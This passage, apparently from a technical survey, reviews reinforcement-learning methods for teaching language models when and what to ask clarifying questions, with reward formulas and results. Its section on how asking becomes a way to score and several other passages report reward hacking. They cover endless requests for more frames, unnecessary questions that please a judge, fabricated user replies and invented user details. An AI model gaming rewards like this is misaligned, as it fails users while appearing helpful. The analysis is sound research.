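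The same Llama 2 model matched AmbigQA's own labels 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% for random choices at the same ask rate and below the 59.0% for the separate model. This low agreement is partly intended, since the method gives no credit for a question if the model can't use the reply. But it also means that the model learned very little from the training about which requests people find ambiguous.

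The examples used at the start of training also affected the results. Llama 2 reached a final F1 of 28.3 when the clarifying questions in those examples were built around answers it had suggested, 25.9 when they were built around human annotations, and 32.8 when both kinds were used. The benefit of questions based on model answers was smaller for Llama 3 and Gemma, perhaps because Llama 2 had supplied the answers for all three.

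In these always-ask systems, one model asked the question and another wrote the final answer. Merging the two into one model lowered performance by 2 to 4 points, so a product that uses one model for both tasks might gain less than the table shows.

### Two earlier methods

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used a similar idea for everyday requests such as "What type of wine goes best with steak?" The best reply depends on the user's tastes, so each simulated user had a persona, such as a bistro owner from Kansas who loves indie music. GPT-4 read the persona and wrote an ideal response. The model being trained, Mistral 7B, couldn't see the persona, so it had to ask about it.

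For each request and persona, the model held ten simulated conversations of up to three question-and-answer rounds. Andukuri and colleagues kept the conversation after which the original model assigned the highest probability to GPT-4's ideal response. They trained the original model on the questions from the best conversations and on responses written after those conversations, and repeated the process with the new model. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final responses to the original model's in 72% of cases.

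Better questions account for only part of that improvement. When the original model wrote the final responses after the trained model's questions, its win rate peaked at 57% and fell to 50% in the third round. Much of the improvement seems to come from learning to use what the user said.

Training on questions alone made the model lose the ability to answer, so it kept asking. Training on GPT-4's ideal responses taught it to invent details about its users, because those responses used facts about the persona that hadn't come up in the conversation. Training the model on its own responses avoided both problems.

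STaR-GATE doesn't teach a model when to ask, because every training conversation contains questions. A few months later, *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which tries to teach this. ACT starts from conversations in which the assistant's turns are labelled as clarifications or answers. It treats the original reply as the preferred one, and Gemini Ultra writes a reply of the other type to serve as the rejected one.

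During training, the model also writes its own reply to each conversation:

1. If the reply asks when the label says to answer, or answers when the label says to ask, it replaces the rejected reply.
2. If the reply matches the label, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives a final answer.
3. If the final answer is close enough to the stored one, the simulated conversation becomes the preferred example. Otherwise it becomes the rejected one.
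4. The model then trains on the updated pair with DPO.

Chen and colleagues tested ACT on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, using very little training data. With 50 PACIFIC conversations, ACT scored an F1 of 57.2 on answers that followed a clarifying question, compared with 43.5 for supervised fine-tuning. Removing the simulated conversations lowered ACT's score to 50.1, direct evidence that looking ahead helped. But the overall F1 of the final answers was nearly the same, 61.9 with ACT and 61.3 with supervised fine-tuning, because most PACIFIC questions don't need clarifying.

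ACT's advantage over supervised fine-tuning shrank with more data. On requests for database queries, ACT produced the right result 43.6% of the time after 50 training conversations, twice the rate of supervised fine-tuning. With 250 conversations, ACT scored 52.3% and supervised fine-tuning scored 51.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on all 14,000 conversations reached 63.1%.

On Abg-CoQA, ACT hardly learned when to ask. After training on 250 conversations, it chose correctly between asking and answering 86.2% of the time, with an F1 of 53.3 averaged over the two choices. A model that never asked would have scored 88.0% and 46.8, the same scores as ordinary DPO.

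Chen and colleagues call their reliance on the labels their biggest limitation. Their method rejects a question at a turn marked "answer" without any simulation, even if the question would have led to a better result. Zhang, Knox and Choi removed this restriction and used the outcome to choose between asking and answering. They also found that scoring questions by whether the model gave the right answers worked better than scoring them by the probability of those answers, as STaR-GATE does. The difference was 5.6 points for Llama 2 but only 0.6 for Llama 3.

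STaR-GATE keeps only the best conversation, and ACT sorts conversations into winners and losers, so both discard information about how good each conversation was. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies each conversation's contribution to training by its reward. One version first compares each reward with the others for the same task, much as GRPO does. This version had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments.

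Those experiments provide little evidence about clarification, however, because the simulated user followed a script and never supplied a missing fact. It asked the model to solve a problem, then to think harder, then to give a final answer. The results are better evidence that the training algorithm works than that it can teach a model to ask useful questions.

### CollabLLM

Factual questions have short answers and usually need one clarification. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the same principle to longer tasks, where the user may not know exactly what they want at the start. They define the multiturn-aware reward (MR) of a reply m, given the conversation so far h and the user's goal g, as

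MR(m) = E[R(h, m, f) | g]

where f is the rest of the conversation, R is a score for the whole conversation, and E is the average over the ways it might continue. R has three parts:

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task score compares the final result with a stored solution. The second term penalises long conversations by subtracting λ for each token, up to a maximum of 1. λ is 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics, so 1,000 tokens subtract 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. For interactivity, a language model rates how engaging the assistant was from 0 to 1.

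Simulating every conversation to its end would take too long, so the method looks ahead by a fixed number of turns, called the window. In the main experiments, the window was two turns, and the reward was the average of three simulated continuations. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. The *CollabLLM* project page uses Twenty Questions as an example of why the reward should depend on the task, because answering too early defeats the purpose of the game.

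In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model assumed that the user wanted everything in lower case and common words removed. CollabLLM asked about the user's preferences first, and its final code passed every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the original model's reply because it looked more complete. A task score for the immediate replies gave both zero, since the original model's was wrong and CollabLLM's contained no solution. CollabLLM's question scored much higher only when the reward included future turns.

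Wu and colleagues built three tests from existing material. In the first, the user wants a document resembling an article from the website Medium, and the BLEU score measures how much the document's wording overlaps with the real article's. In the second, a program tests the final code. In the third, a language model checks the final answer to a hard mathematics problem. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways, including PPO and an online form of DPO, in which the model generates new replies as it learns.

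| Measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Code: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: right answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 78 | 92 |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 41 | 52 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 52 | 60 |
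| Documents: tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Code: tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,350 | 1,310 |
| Maths: tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,590 | 2,370 |

Compared with the prompted model, the model trained with online DPO improved task scores by an average of 18.5% and interactivity by 46.3%, and its conversations were 13.3% shorter. These are relative changes. On the mathematics problems, the absolute gain was 4 percentage points, or 8 more problems solved out of 200, which could be chance. The tests together give stronger evidence for CollabLLM, because the trained models beat the prompted one on every measure in the table.

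The gains might also come partly from GPT-4o, which wrote the assistant's side of the conversations for the first stage of training. Wu and colleagues ran a comparison on the document task that helps separate this effect from the reward's, because they varied only the reward. Windows of one to three turns generally gave better results than rewards for the immediate reply, and a window of two was a reasonable compromise between performance and computing time.

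After training on code, CollabLLM also asked for clarification more often on a different kind of task. It did so for about 53% of the ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA and 28% of the clear ones, compared with about 16% and 10% for the original model. Its selectivity, the gap between the two rates, rose from 7 to 25 percentage points, while GPT-4o's was 11. But it also asked for clarification on clear questions nearly three times as often, and because most Abg-CoQA questions are clear, most of its requests there were probably unnecessary.

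### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with either the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM, without knowing which. They had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, and they rated it along the way and at the end.

The paper reports that CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The first figure appears to be in percentage points and to concern the finished document, since 56.9% of people rated their CollabLLM document "very good", compared with 39.3% for the original model. CollabLLM also got a high rating for engaging conversation from 63.8% of people, compared with 42.6% for the original model.

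Conversations lasted 28 minutes on average, so the time saved was about three minutes. This saving is hard to interpret because people had to complete at least eight exchanges, even when the assistant understood them quickly. Some of it may come from shorter replies, which take less time to generate and read.

The prompted model is the most useful comparison because it shows how well an instruction to ask works on its own. People spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the prompted model. One person complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM had a milder version of the same fault, and one of its users had to repeat information.

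This is much better evidence than a simulated test, but it covers only writing, where an assistant's questions can give people ideas. Other training of this kind has failed to carry over to real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found that people did not clearly prefer an assistant trained with a role-playing language model over the untrained one.

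### Rewarding interactivity directly

CollabLLM's reward can give a question credit even if the final result is no better. Its interactivity judge gives top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and low marks to one that asks few.

Suppose a model asks a question about a coding task, and two of three simulated conversations end in working code. Each uses 1,000 tokens and scores 0.8 for interactivity. The conversations are worth 1.3, 1.3 and 0.3, an average of 0.97. Now suppose the model answers at once instead, and one of three conversations of the same length ends in working code. Each scores 0.3 for interactivity, and the average is 0.13. Asking the question has an advantage of 0.83, of which 0.33 comes from producing working code more often and 0.50 from the judge's higher interactivity scores.

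The large rise in measured interactivity therefore mostly shows that the model learned to do what it was rewarded for. It is harder to say whether the interactivity term also improved the task results, because no experiment removed only that term. Two findings suggest that it wasn't the main cause. When Wu and colleagues used a reward that included interactivity but covered only the immediate reply, the model did worse on the document task than when the reward covered a window of future turns. Online DPO also scored well above PPO on interactivity in documents and code, but PPO had better task scores on both.

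A judge of interactivity may also be poor at telling a good question from a mediocre one. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026), which trains models to recommend films, gives an example in which a judge like CollabLLM's scored two replies to a request for a comedy 0.9 and 0.8. A measure of how much each reply reduced uncertainty about the right film scored them 1.728 and 0.733. But the paper also provides some outside support for CollabLLM. Training with CollabLLM's method raised the share of simulated conversations that found the right film from 21.5% to 26.6% on one dataset and from 25.4% to 30.0% on another.

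Later designs can omit the judge of interactivity. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) defines the reward as task performance minus a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages. A question therefore raises the reward only if it improves the result or shortens the conversation, which is closer to the basic rule for when to ask.

### Answer keys, simulation and credit

All four methods still need something to compare the final answer with. Zhang, Knox and Choi's method needs a stored answer for every interpretation, which they note can be expensive to collect. CollabLLM's document task uses an existing article as the target, but someone who wants help with a blog post would be happy with many different posts, most of which share few phrases with any one article.

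A language model can supply a standard for judging replies when none exists. In a small test of STaR-GATE, Llama 3 8B had a win rate of 65% when it learned from ideal responses written by another copy of itself, and 66% when GPT-4 wrote them. Suh and colleagues used no stored answers; their judges saw the user's hidden goal and graded the conversation. Grading this way extends the method to open-ended requests, but the model may then learn to please the judge rather than the user.

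The number of simulated messages grows quickly. With three users and six candidate questions, Zhang, Knox and Choi's method needs 18 simulated replies and 18 final answers for a single request. CollabLLM simulates three continuations of two turns each for every reply it scores, or up to six messages from the user and six from the model. Simulating more turns would capture benefits that appear later, but it would take more computation.

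The source of the training conversations also matters. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) classes CollabLLM as training on fixed conversation logs, where the model practises replying in situations its own earlier replies might never have produced. This description fits CollabLLM's offline versions better than its online ones. The model can instead hold entire conversations during training, but then each update needs new simulations.

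A score for a whole conversation also doesn't show which turn earned it. If a model asks for a dog's weight, age and name and then gives the right dose, Mukherjee and colleagues' method credits all three questions equally, although the name was useless. *EIBench* (2026), which trains models to respond to people's emotions, identifies the same problem with a single reward at the end.

CollabLLM partly avoids this by comparing different replies at the same point in a conversation. If one reply leads to better results on average, it probably caused the difference, although an estimate from three simulations is noisy. A reply that contains two questions still gets only one score.

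Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* that estimating each step's contribution by repeated simulation can take 8 to 10 times as many samples. They instead train a second model to divide the final reward among the turns. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the user's next reaction as a separate source of credit.

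## Rewarding when to ask and what to ask

A model that handles an ambiguous request well decides both whether to ask a question and what to ask. A score for the final answer does not separate these two decisions, even when training lets the conversation continue after the question.

The PACIFIC question about the operating loss carryforward comes with a financial table that covers 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, so the right answer is 73,260. Suppose a model attempts the question five times, scoring 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In two attempts, it asks "Which period are you asking about?" and is told 2019, but in one of these it then misreads the table. In the third, it asks "Could you provide more context?", learns nothing, and guesses the right year by chance. In the last two, it guesses without asking and is right once.

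GRPO, which compares each attempt with the rest of its group, gives the three right attempts an advantage of +0.82 and the two wrong ones −1.22. Training then encourages the vague question and the lucky guess as strongly as the good question. It also discourages the good question that came before the misreading. Over thousands of attempts, training should still reinforce the good question more than the others, because it leads to right answers more often, but the signal is weak. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a good question followed by a failed task an "honorable failure". If every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing even from the good questions.

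Li, Wu and Meng trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, scoring only its final answers. A simulated user replied to the model's clarifying questions, so asking could raise its score. Even so, the trained model asked for clarification on only 8.7% of the ambiguous questions and 3.5% of the clear ones.

### A reward for what to ask

Their method, CIGAsk, adds a separate reward for each decision. The reward for what to ask is the "counterfactual information gain". A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the right answer with the user's reply in the conversation, and again with the reply removed:

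gain = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the reward for a question ranges from −0.15 to 0.6. If the frozen model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.2 without the user's reply and 0.8 with the reply "2019", the gain is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and the reward is 0.42. If the model instead asks "Could you provide more context?", the user may only repeat the original question. If that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.22, the gain is 0.10 and the reward is 0.03.

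Because the gain concerns the answer and not the user's intent, a question that reveals the intent without changing the answer earns almost nothing.

### A reward for when to ask

Information gain can't teach a model to start asking, because an attempt without a question receives none. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus that depends on the dataset's label for the request:

| Request | Model asks at least once | Model never asks |
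|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +ρ | −ρ |
| Clear | −ρ | 0 |

In the main experiments, ρ is 0.3. Even a useless question earns the bonus on an ambiguous request, so the bonus must be combined with the other reward.

The zero in the last cell, for correctly not asking, lowers the threshold for asking. Let b be the model's estimate of the probability that a request is ambiguous. Asking earns bρ − (1 − b)ρ on average and not asking earns −bρ, a difference of (3b − 1)ρ. Judged by the bonus alone, the model should ask whenever b is above a third. If correctly not asking also earned +ρ, the threshold would be a half. GRPO rescales the scores in each group, which makes these thresholds approximate, but the bonus still favours asking. This helps when the starting model never asks, but it also encourages unnecessary questions.

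### Combining the two

CIGAsk adds the bonus to the score for the final answer, and GRPO compares these totals across the group as usual. It compares the information gains separately, only with those of other questions in the group, and applies the result only at the question:

advantage at a question = advantage of the attempt's total + advantage of the question's gain

With the rewards above, the five attempts at the PACIFIC question have totals of 1.3, 0.3, 1.3, 0.7 and −0.3.

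| Attempt | Final answer | Final score alone | CIGAsk: at the question | CIGAsk: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period | Right | +0.82 | +1.75 | +1.05 |
| Asks which period | Wrong | −1.22 | +0.12 | −0.59 |
| Asks for more context | Right | +0.82 | −0.37 | +1.05 |
| Guesses | Right | +0.82 | none | +0.07 |
| Guesses | Wrong | −1.22 | none | −1.57 |

Training now slightly reinforces the good question, even though the model then misread the table. It discourages the vague question, even though the answer was right, and barely reinforces the lucky guess.

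### Results on PACIFIC

Li, Wu and Meng first fine-tuned the model on about 1,300 example conversations, then trained it with CIGAsk for up to 300 steps. The model could ask up to three questions in each attempt, and GPT-4o played the user. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results with and without each reward.

| Training | F1 overall | F1 after a question | Asked: ambiguous | Asked: clear |
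|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.581 | none asked | 0% | 0% |
| Final score only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning improved the model's answers but did not teach it to ask clarifying questions. Removing the bonus cut the ask rate on ambiguous questions from 87.3% to 17.1%, so the model learned when to ask mainly from the labels. Removing the bonus also roughly doubled the share of the model's questions that failed. In the most common failure, the model asked a question and then wrote a plausible reply itself instead of waiting for the user.

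Removing the information-gain reward lowered F1 after a clarifying question from 0.768 to 0.700 but barely changed selectivity, which went from 61 to 60 percentage points. The model also asked for clarification on fewer clear requests. This makes sense because a reply can make the right answer more likely even when the request was clear, in which case the model is rewarded for an unnecessary question. In the 3-billion-parameter model, removing the reward brought F1 after a clarifying question close to zero, though the model asked about as often as before.

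Only 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so with an ask rate of 26.0% on clear questions, about three in five of the full model's requests for clarification would be unnecessary. In 1,000 such questions, it would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. The reward isn't the only cause, because when Li, Wu and Meng trained Gemma 2 9B the same way, it asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. At those rates, about one in six of its requests would be unnecessary.

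The F1 scores are less certain than the ask rates. Each comes from a single training run, and they don't change smoothly with the size of the bonus. F1 is 0.736 with no bonus (ρ = 0), 0.702 at ρ = 0.1, 0.795 at ρ = 0.3 and 0.703 at ρ = 0.5. A small bonus is unlikely to be worse than both no bonus and a larger one, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The ask rate on ambiguous questions was at least 68% with every bonus tested, far above the 17.1% without one.

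Freezing the copy that scores the questions also seems to matter. When the model being trained scored its own questions, F1 fell to 0.607, lower than with no information reward, and the ask rate on ambiguous questions fell to 23.3%. Li, Wu and Meng attribute this to the reward for the same question shifting as the model changes. But other researchers have trained models successfully with a scorer that changes, so freezing may matter more in some set-ups.

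### Lists of missing facts

CIGAsk needs a label for every request. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) uses more detailed supervision, a list of what each request is missing. A language model removes details from a complete question and records each one. For example, it shortens a description of a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain to "A patient presents with chest pain". The list of missing details includes his age, medical history, sudden onset of pain and ECG findings.

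During training, a second language model plays the user, marks the final answer and judges which of the listed details each question covers.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Last turn: right answer | +1.0 |
| Last turn: wrong answer | −1.0 |
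| Last turn: still asking | −2.0 |

On AskMind, the part of their AskBench benchmark with missing details, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of answers it gave after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. But many of those details can't have been essential, because Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56.7% right despite obtaining every detail in only 12.4% of cases.

The trained model also asked about requests that were already clear. On IN3, a set of vague and clear tasks for agents, it asked about 94.1% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear tasks directly, down from 100%. A second version, which Zhao and colleagues trained to correct users' false claims, answered 50% of the clear tasks directly. All the published scores on the clear tasks are multiples of an eighth, so they are probably based on only eight tasks. Still, the reward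 makes this result likely, because every training request that Zhao and colleagues describe has something missing or wrong, and the model loses 2 points for answering before the last turn. It therefore gets no training in recognising a complete request.

Another result casts some doubt on the accuracy gains. The second version scored 99% on complete medical exam questions, compared with 65% before training and 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Learning to question false claims can't plausibly raise a model of this size to 99%. The training data included medical exam questions, so overlap with the test is one possible explanation.

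### Judging the wording of a question

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) study booking tasks, where an agent has to fill slots such as a restaurant's area and price range. They generated 25,000 conversations in which the user's words could plausibly mean several values for a slot, and marked the turns where the agent should ask. One part of the reward is for putting the reasoning and the question in the required format, and the other is a language model's rating of the question for qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity.

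The model gets no reward for completing the booking, yet its success rate on a set of such tasks rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, compared with 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. A reward for completing the task is therefore not essential if the other rewards are good enough. But this judge rates how the question is worded, not whether the user's reply helps with the task, so it can give a high rating to a useless question.

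Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, compared a judge's rating with information gain as the reward for training a small model to ask questions on behalf of a separate customer-service agent. They trained the model only on retail tasks. On new retail tasks, the agent completed 18.3% with either reward and 16.5% when nobody asked questions. On airline tasks, it completed 17.3% with the information-gain model, 8.0% with the judge-rated model and 14.3% with no questions, so the judge-rated model's questions appear to have lowered the agent's completion rate. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the gap between 17.3% and 14.3% is one or two tasks, but the gap between 17.3% and 8.0% is harder to attribute to chance.

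### Rewards that need no ambiguity labels

Deng and colleagues also avoid labels. Their reward is the gain in the model's log-likelihood of the user's full goal, averaged over the words of the goal. If the model stays silent, the likelihood doesn't change and the reward is zero. A question that adds only distracting text can make the goal less likely and earn a negative reward, so silence is the better choice. Training reduced the number of questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. The model being trained was also the scorer, which Li, Wu and Meng found harmful, but here the reward rose steadily. The method requires a written statement of what the user wants, which is easy to supply for a simulated user but rarely available for a real one.

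InfoPO, the method from Kong and colleagues, doesn't need the user's goal or the right answer to score a question. It looks at what the agent does next, and compares the probability of that action given the user's reply with its probability when the text "No information found." replaces the reply:

reward = average over the words of the next action of [log P(word, given the reply) − log P(word, without it)]

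If the user answers "Thursday" and the agent then searches for Thursday flights, the question earns a high reward because that search would have been unlikely without the reply. InfoPO adds this reward to the task score and gives it the most weight when every attempt in the group has scored the same. The agent can then learn from good questions even when all its attempts fail.

The weakness is that a reply can change the next action for the worse. An agent that misunderstands "Thursday" and searches for flights on every Thursday of the year has also changed its next action. Kong and colleagues prove that an agent can't succeed reliably without enough information. For example, to pick the right one of four equally likely intents 90% of the time, it needs total rewards averaging at least 0.95. They don't prove that an agent with high rewards will succeed, and only the task score discourages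 useless changes.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, argue that the reward should be the benefit to the task itself. In their example, an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but can't help with the choice, whereas asking about an arrival deadline can. CLEAT measures this by simulating the rest of the conversation several times from the same point:

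value of asking = average result after asking − average result if the agent carries on

If the agent books a suitable flight in three of four simulations after asking about the deadline, and in two of four when it continues on its own, the question is worth 0.25. The agent may still ask other questions when it continues on its own, so the difference measures what this question adds. This measure is close to the value of information, but it depends on how the agent uses a reply rather than on how an ideal decision maker would. A question's value therefore changes during training. It may rise as the agent gets better at using replies, and fall as the agent gets better at managing on its own.

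CLEAT trains a small second model, the controller, to predict these values, and keeps updating it as the agent improves. When the controller stopped learning after the first stage, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests. In use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the best average score on each of the ten tests. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method and 35.4% for InfoPO. On IN3 it correctly chose between asking and proceeding 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the next best. Its lead on seven of the other eight tests was under three points, often little more than the variation between runs.

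Kong and colleagues report that InfoPO outperforms methods based on GRPO by 14 to 16%. In tests by Huang and colleagues, InfoPO scored higher than plain GRPO on AskMind (46.3% versus 39.7%) but lower on travel planning (35.4% versus 42.3%).

Huang and colleagues also tried choosing which questions to simulate by estimated information gain instead of predicted value. On two of six tests, airline and telecom service, the agent then did worse than with no guidance. They suggest this may be because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

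### An adjustable penalty per question

CLEAT's threshold of zero means that any expected improvement justifies a question unless the task's own score already counts the user's trouble. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* puts the trouble into the reward:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The developer states α and β in the prompt, and the model learns to adapt to them. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask when α is 2 but not when α is 20. A low β favours listing several interpretations with an answer to each, and high values of both α and β favour a single guess.

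After training, Gemma 2 9B asked about 55% of AmbigQA questions when the penalty α was 0, 43% when it was 2 and 18% when it was 20. It also behaved sensibly at values of α between and beyond those used in training. Prompting alone was unreliable. As the penalty rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, from 24% to 50%, while Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, but only from 34% to 22%.

On PACIFIC, the study worked out in hindsight which response scored best for each question and penalty. Averaged over the penalties, the best policy asked for clarification on about 43% of ambiguous questions and 16% of clear ones, while the model did so on about 43% and 21%. Asking about every ambiguous request is therefore a poor target when questions carry a penalty, so CIGAsk's high ask rate is not necessarily an advantage.

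The designs differ most in what someone has to prepare before training.

| Method | What teaches it when to ask | What teaches it what to ask | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | Bonus of ±ρ or 0 | Gain in likelihood of the right answer | Ambiguity labels, right answers |
| AskBench training | Penalty for answering early | Number of missing details covered | A list of missing details, right answers |
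| SpeakRL | Marked turns | A judge's rating | Marked conversations |
| Deng and colleagues | Zero for staying silent | Gain in likelihood of the user's goal | The user's goal in words |
| InfoPO | Task score | Change in the next action | Task score |
| CLEAT | Measured value of asking | Measured value of asking | Task score, candidate questions, repeatable simulations |
| Steerable self-play | Accuracy minus penalties | Accuracy minus penalties | Every reading and its answer |

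The last four need no ambiguity labels, but only InfoPO and CLEAT calculate the reward without a written record of what the user meant. Both still need a way to score the completed task and a simulated user with a goal.

### How asking becomes a way to score

A fixed reward for asking lets a model earn reward without doing the task. The clearest case is *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which studies models' requests for help with images. If blocks hide an object, for example, the model should ask the user to move them. In training, a right answer earned 1, a valid request for help earned 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and anything else earned 0. Each training attempt was a single reply, so a request earned its reward whether or not the next image would have helped.

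In this set-up, a model maximises its reward by answering only when its chance of being right is greater than the reward for a request. If a request earns 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If a request earns 1, it is never worse than an answer, even when the object is in plain view.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The videos are tutorials from the ChangeIt dataset. The first frame is often uninformative, and the model can ask to see another.

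| Reward for a request | Requests per item, all scenarios | Requests per item, videos | Accuracy, videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 52.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 55.6% |
| 1.0 | 15.1 | 18.6 | 5.4% |

With equal rewards, the model repeatedly asked for another frame and rarely gave an answer, so its accuracy on the videos fell below where it had started. But LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, trained in the same way, made 3.7 requests per item, and its average accuracy rose from 4.5% to 40.7%. When an image is clear, a right answer and a request both score 1, so the reward favours neither. Whether a trained model mostly answers or mostly asks may therefore depend on how it behaved before training.

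A high rate of requests can be misleading even without such training. De Min and colleagues replaced the sensible requests in a list of options with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a drawing. One model, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B, then chose a request 49% of the time, up from 37%. It seems to have chosen requests as an alternative to "I don't know" rather than as a way to get information. Rewarding every request, relevant or not, would reinforce this behavior.

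An overly helpful simulated user creates a different loophole. If it reveals its whole goal whenever the model asks "Can you tell me more?", a vague question yields as much information gain as a precise one. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a strict user that gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. The simulated user in CIGAsk likewise responds to vague questions by asking exactly what the model needs.

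A method that trains on the highest-scoring conversations may pick ones where the model guessed the user's meaning correctly by chance and avoided the penalty for asking. Steerable self-play reduces this risk by first averaging the reward over all the readings of a request to find whether asking, guessing or listing works best overall. It then trains only on conversations that follow the best strategy.

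### Transfer to new domains

Several of these experiments tested models outside the tasks they had trained on. Deng and colleagues used their retail-trained model with five agents, and average success on the airline tasks rose from 24.5% to 29.9%. CLEAT scored highest on two conversational games that it hadn't trained on, though its lead over the next best method was small. After the AskBench training, Qwen2.5-7B obtained every missing fact in 83.5% of QuestBench's maths problems, up from 37.9%, and its accuracy rose from 32.0% to 53.9%. QuestBench was fairly close to its training, which included maths problems with details removed.

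The evidence for CIGAsk is weaker. Li, Wu and Meng report good results on Abg-CoQA and AmbigQA, but they trained a new model for each, so the results show that the method works on other datasets, not that a trained model's skill carries over to them. They also gave the model trained on PACIFIC two sets of ordinary factual questions from outside its training data. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in the other, which came from Natural Questions, and its accuracy was no worse than the original model's. They take the low rates as a sign that it doesn't over-ask. But AmbigQA's questions also come from Natural Questions, and annotators found about half of those ambiguous. By that standard, the model missed most of the cases where it could have asked. Some of its questions were good, such as "Which year are you asking about?" when a user wanted to know who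 won an Oscar "this month".

In ProactiveBench, De Min and colleagues trained the models only on sketches and cropped photographs. With a reward of 0.5 for a request, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 4.9% to 18.3% on objects seen from an unhelpful angle and from 0% to 11.4% on hidden objects. It could identify all the hidden objects once they were uncovered. The endless asking appeared on tutorial videos, which weren't in the training data either, so it spread to new tasks as readily as useful asking did.

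## Simulated users and how they differ from people

Most methods for teaching models to ask clarifying questions, and most tests of how well they ask them, rely on simulated users because people are too slow and expensive to answer every question a model asks during training. But a model trained this way learns which questions work on the simulated user, and that skill only helps with people who answer similarly.

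### Building a simulated user

The prompt for a simulated user usually describes what the user wants, including facts missing from the request, and sets rules for revealing them. For ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a very short prompt containing the question, what the user meant by it and some background. The simulated user must answer the assistant's clarifying question in one sentence, using only that material. If the material doesn't cover it, the simulated user replies "That is irrelevant."

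*iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, gives an example of an exchange working as intended. The user says a friend paid for both their tickets to a show and tells the agent to send the friend the user's share. The agent asks which friend, and the user says Theo Nguyen. The agent asks how much to send, and the user says $85. The agent has to ask for both facts and gets one per question.

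Suppose the agent asks only "Is there anything else I should know?" A badly designed simulator might reply "Yes, it was Theo Nguyen, and my share was $85." The agent can now make the payment even if it never noticed that it didn't know whom to pay. A real person who hadn't noticed the omission might just say no.

Deng and colleagues trained with a strict simulator because of this weakness. When they trained the agent with their standard simulator, which they kept for testing, it soon asked such questions repeatedly.

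### Stopping leaks

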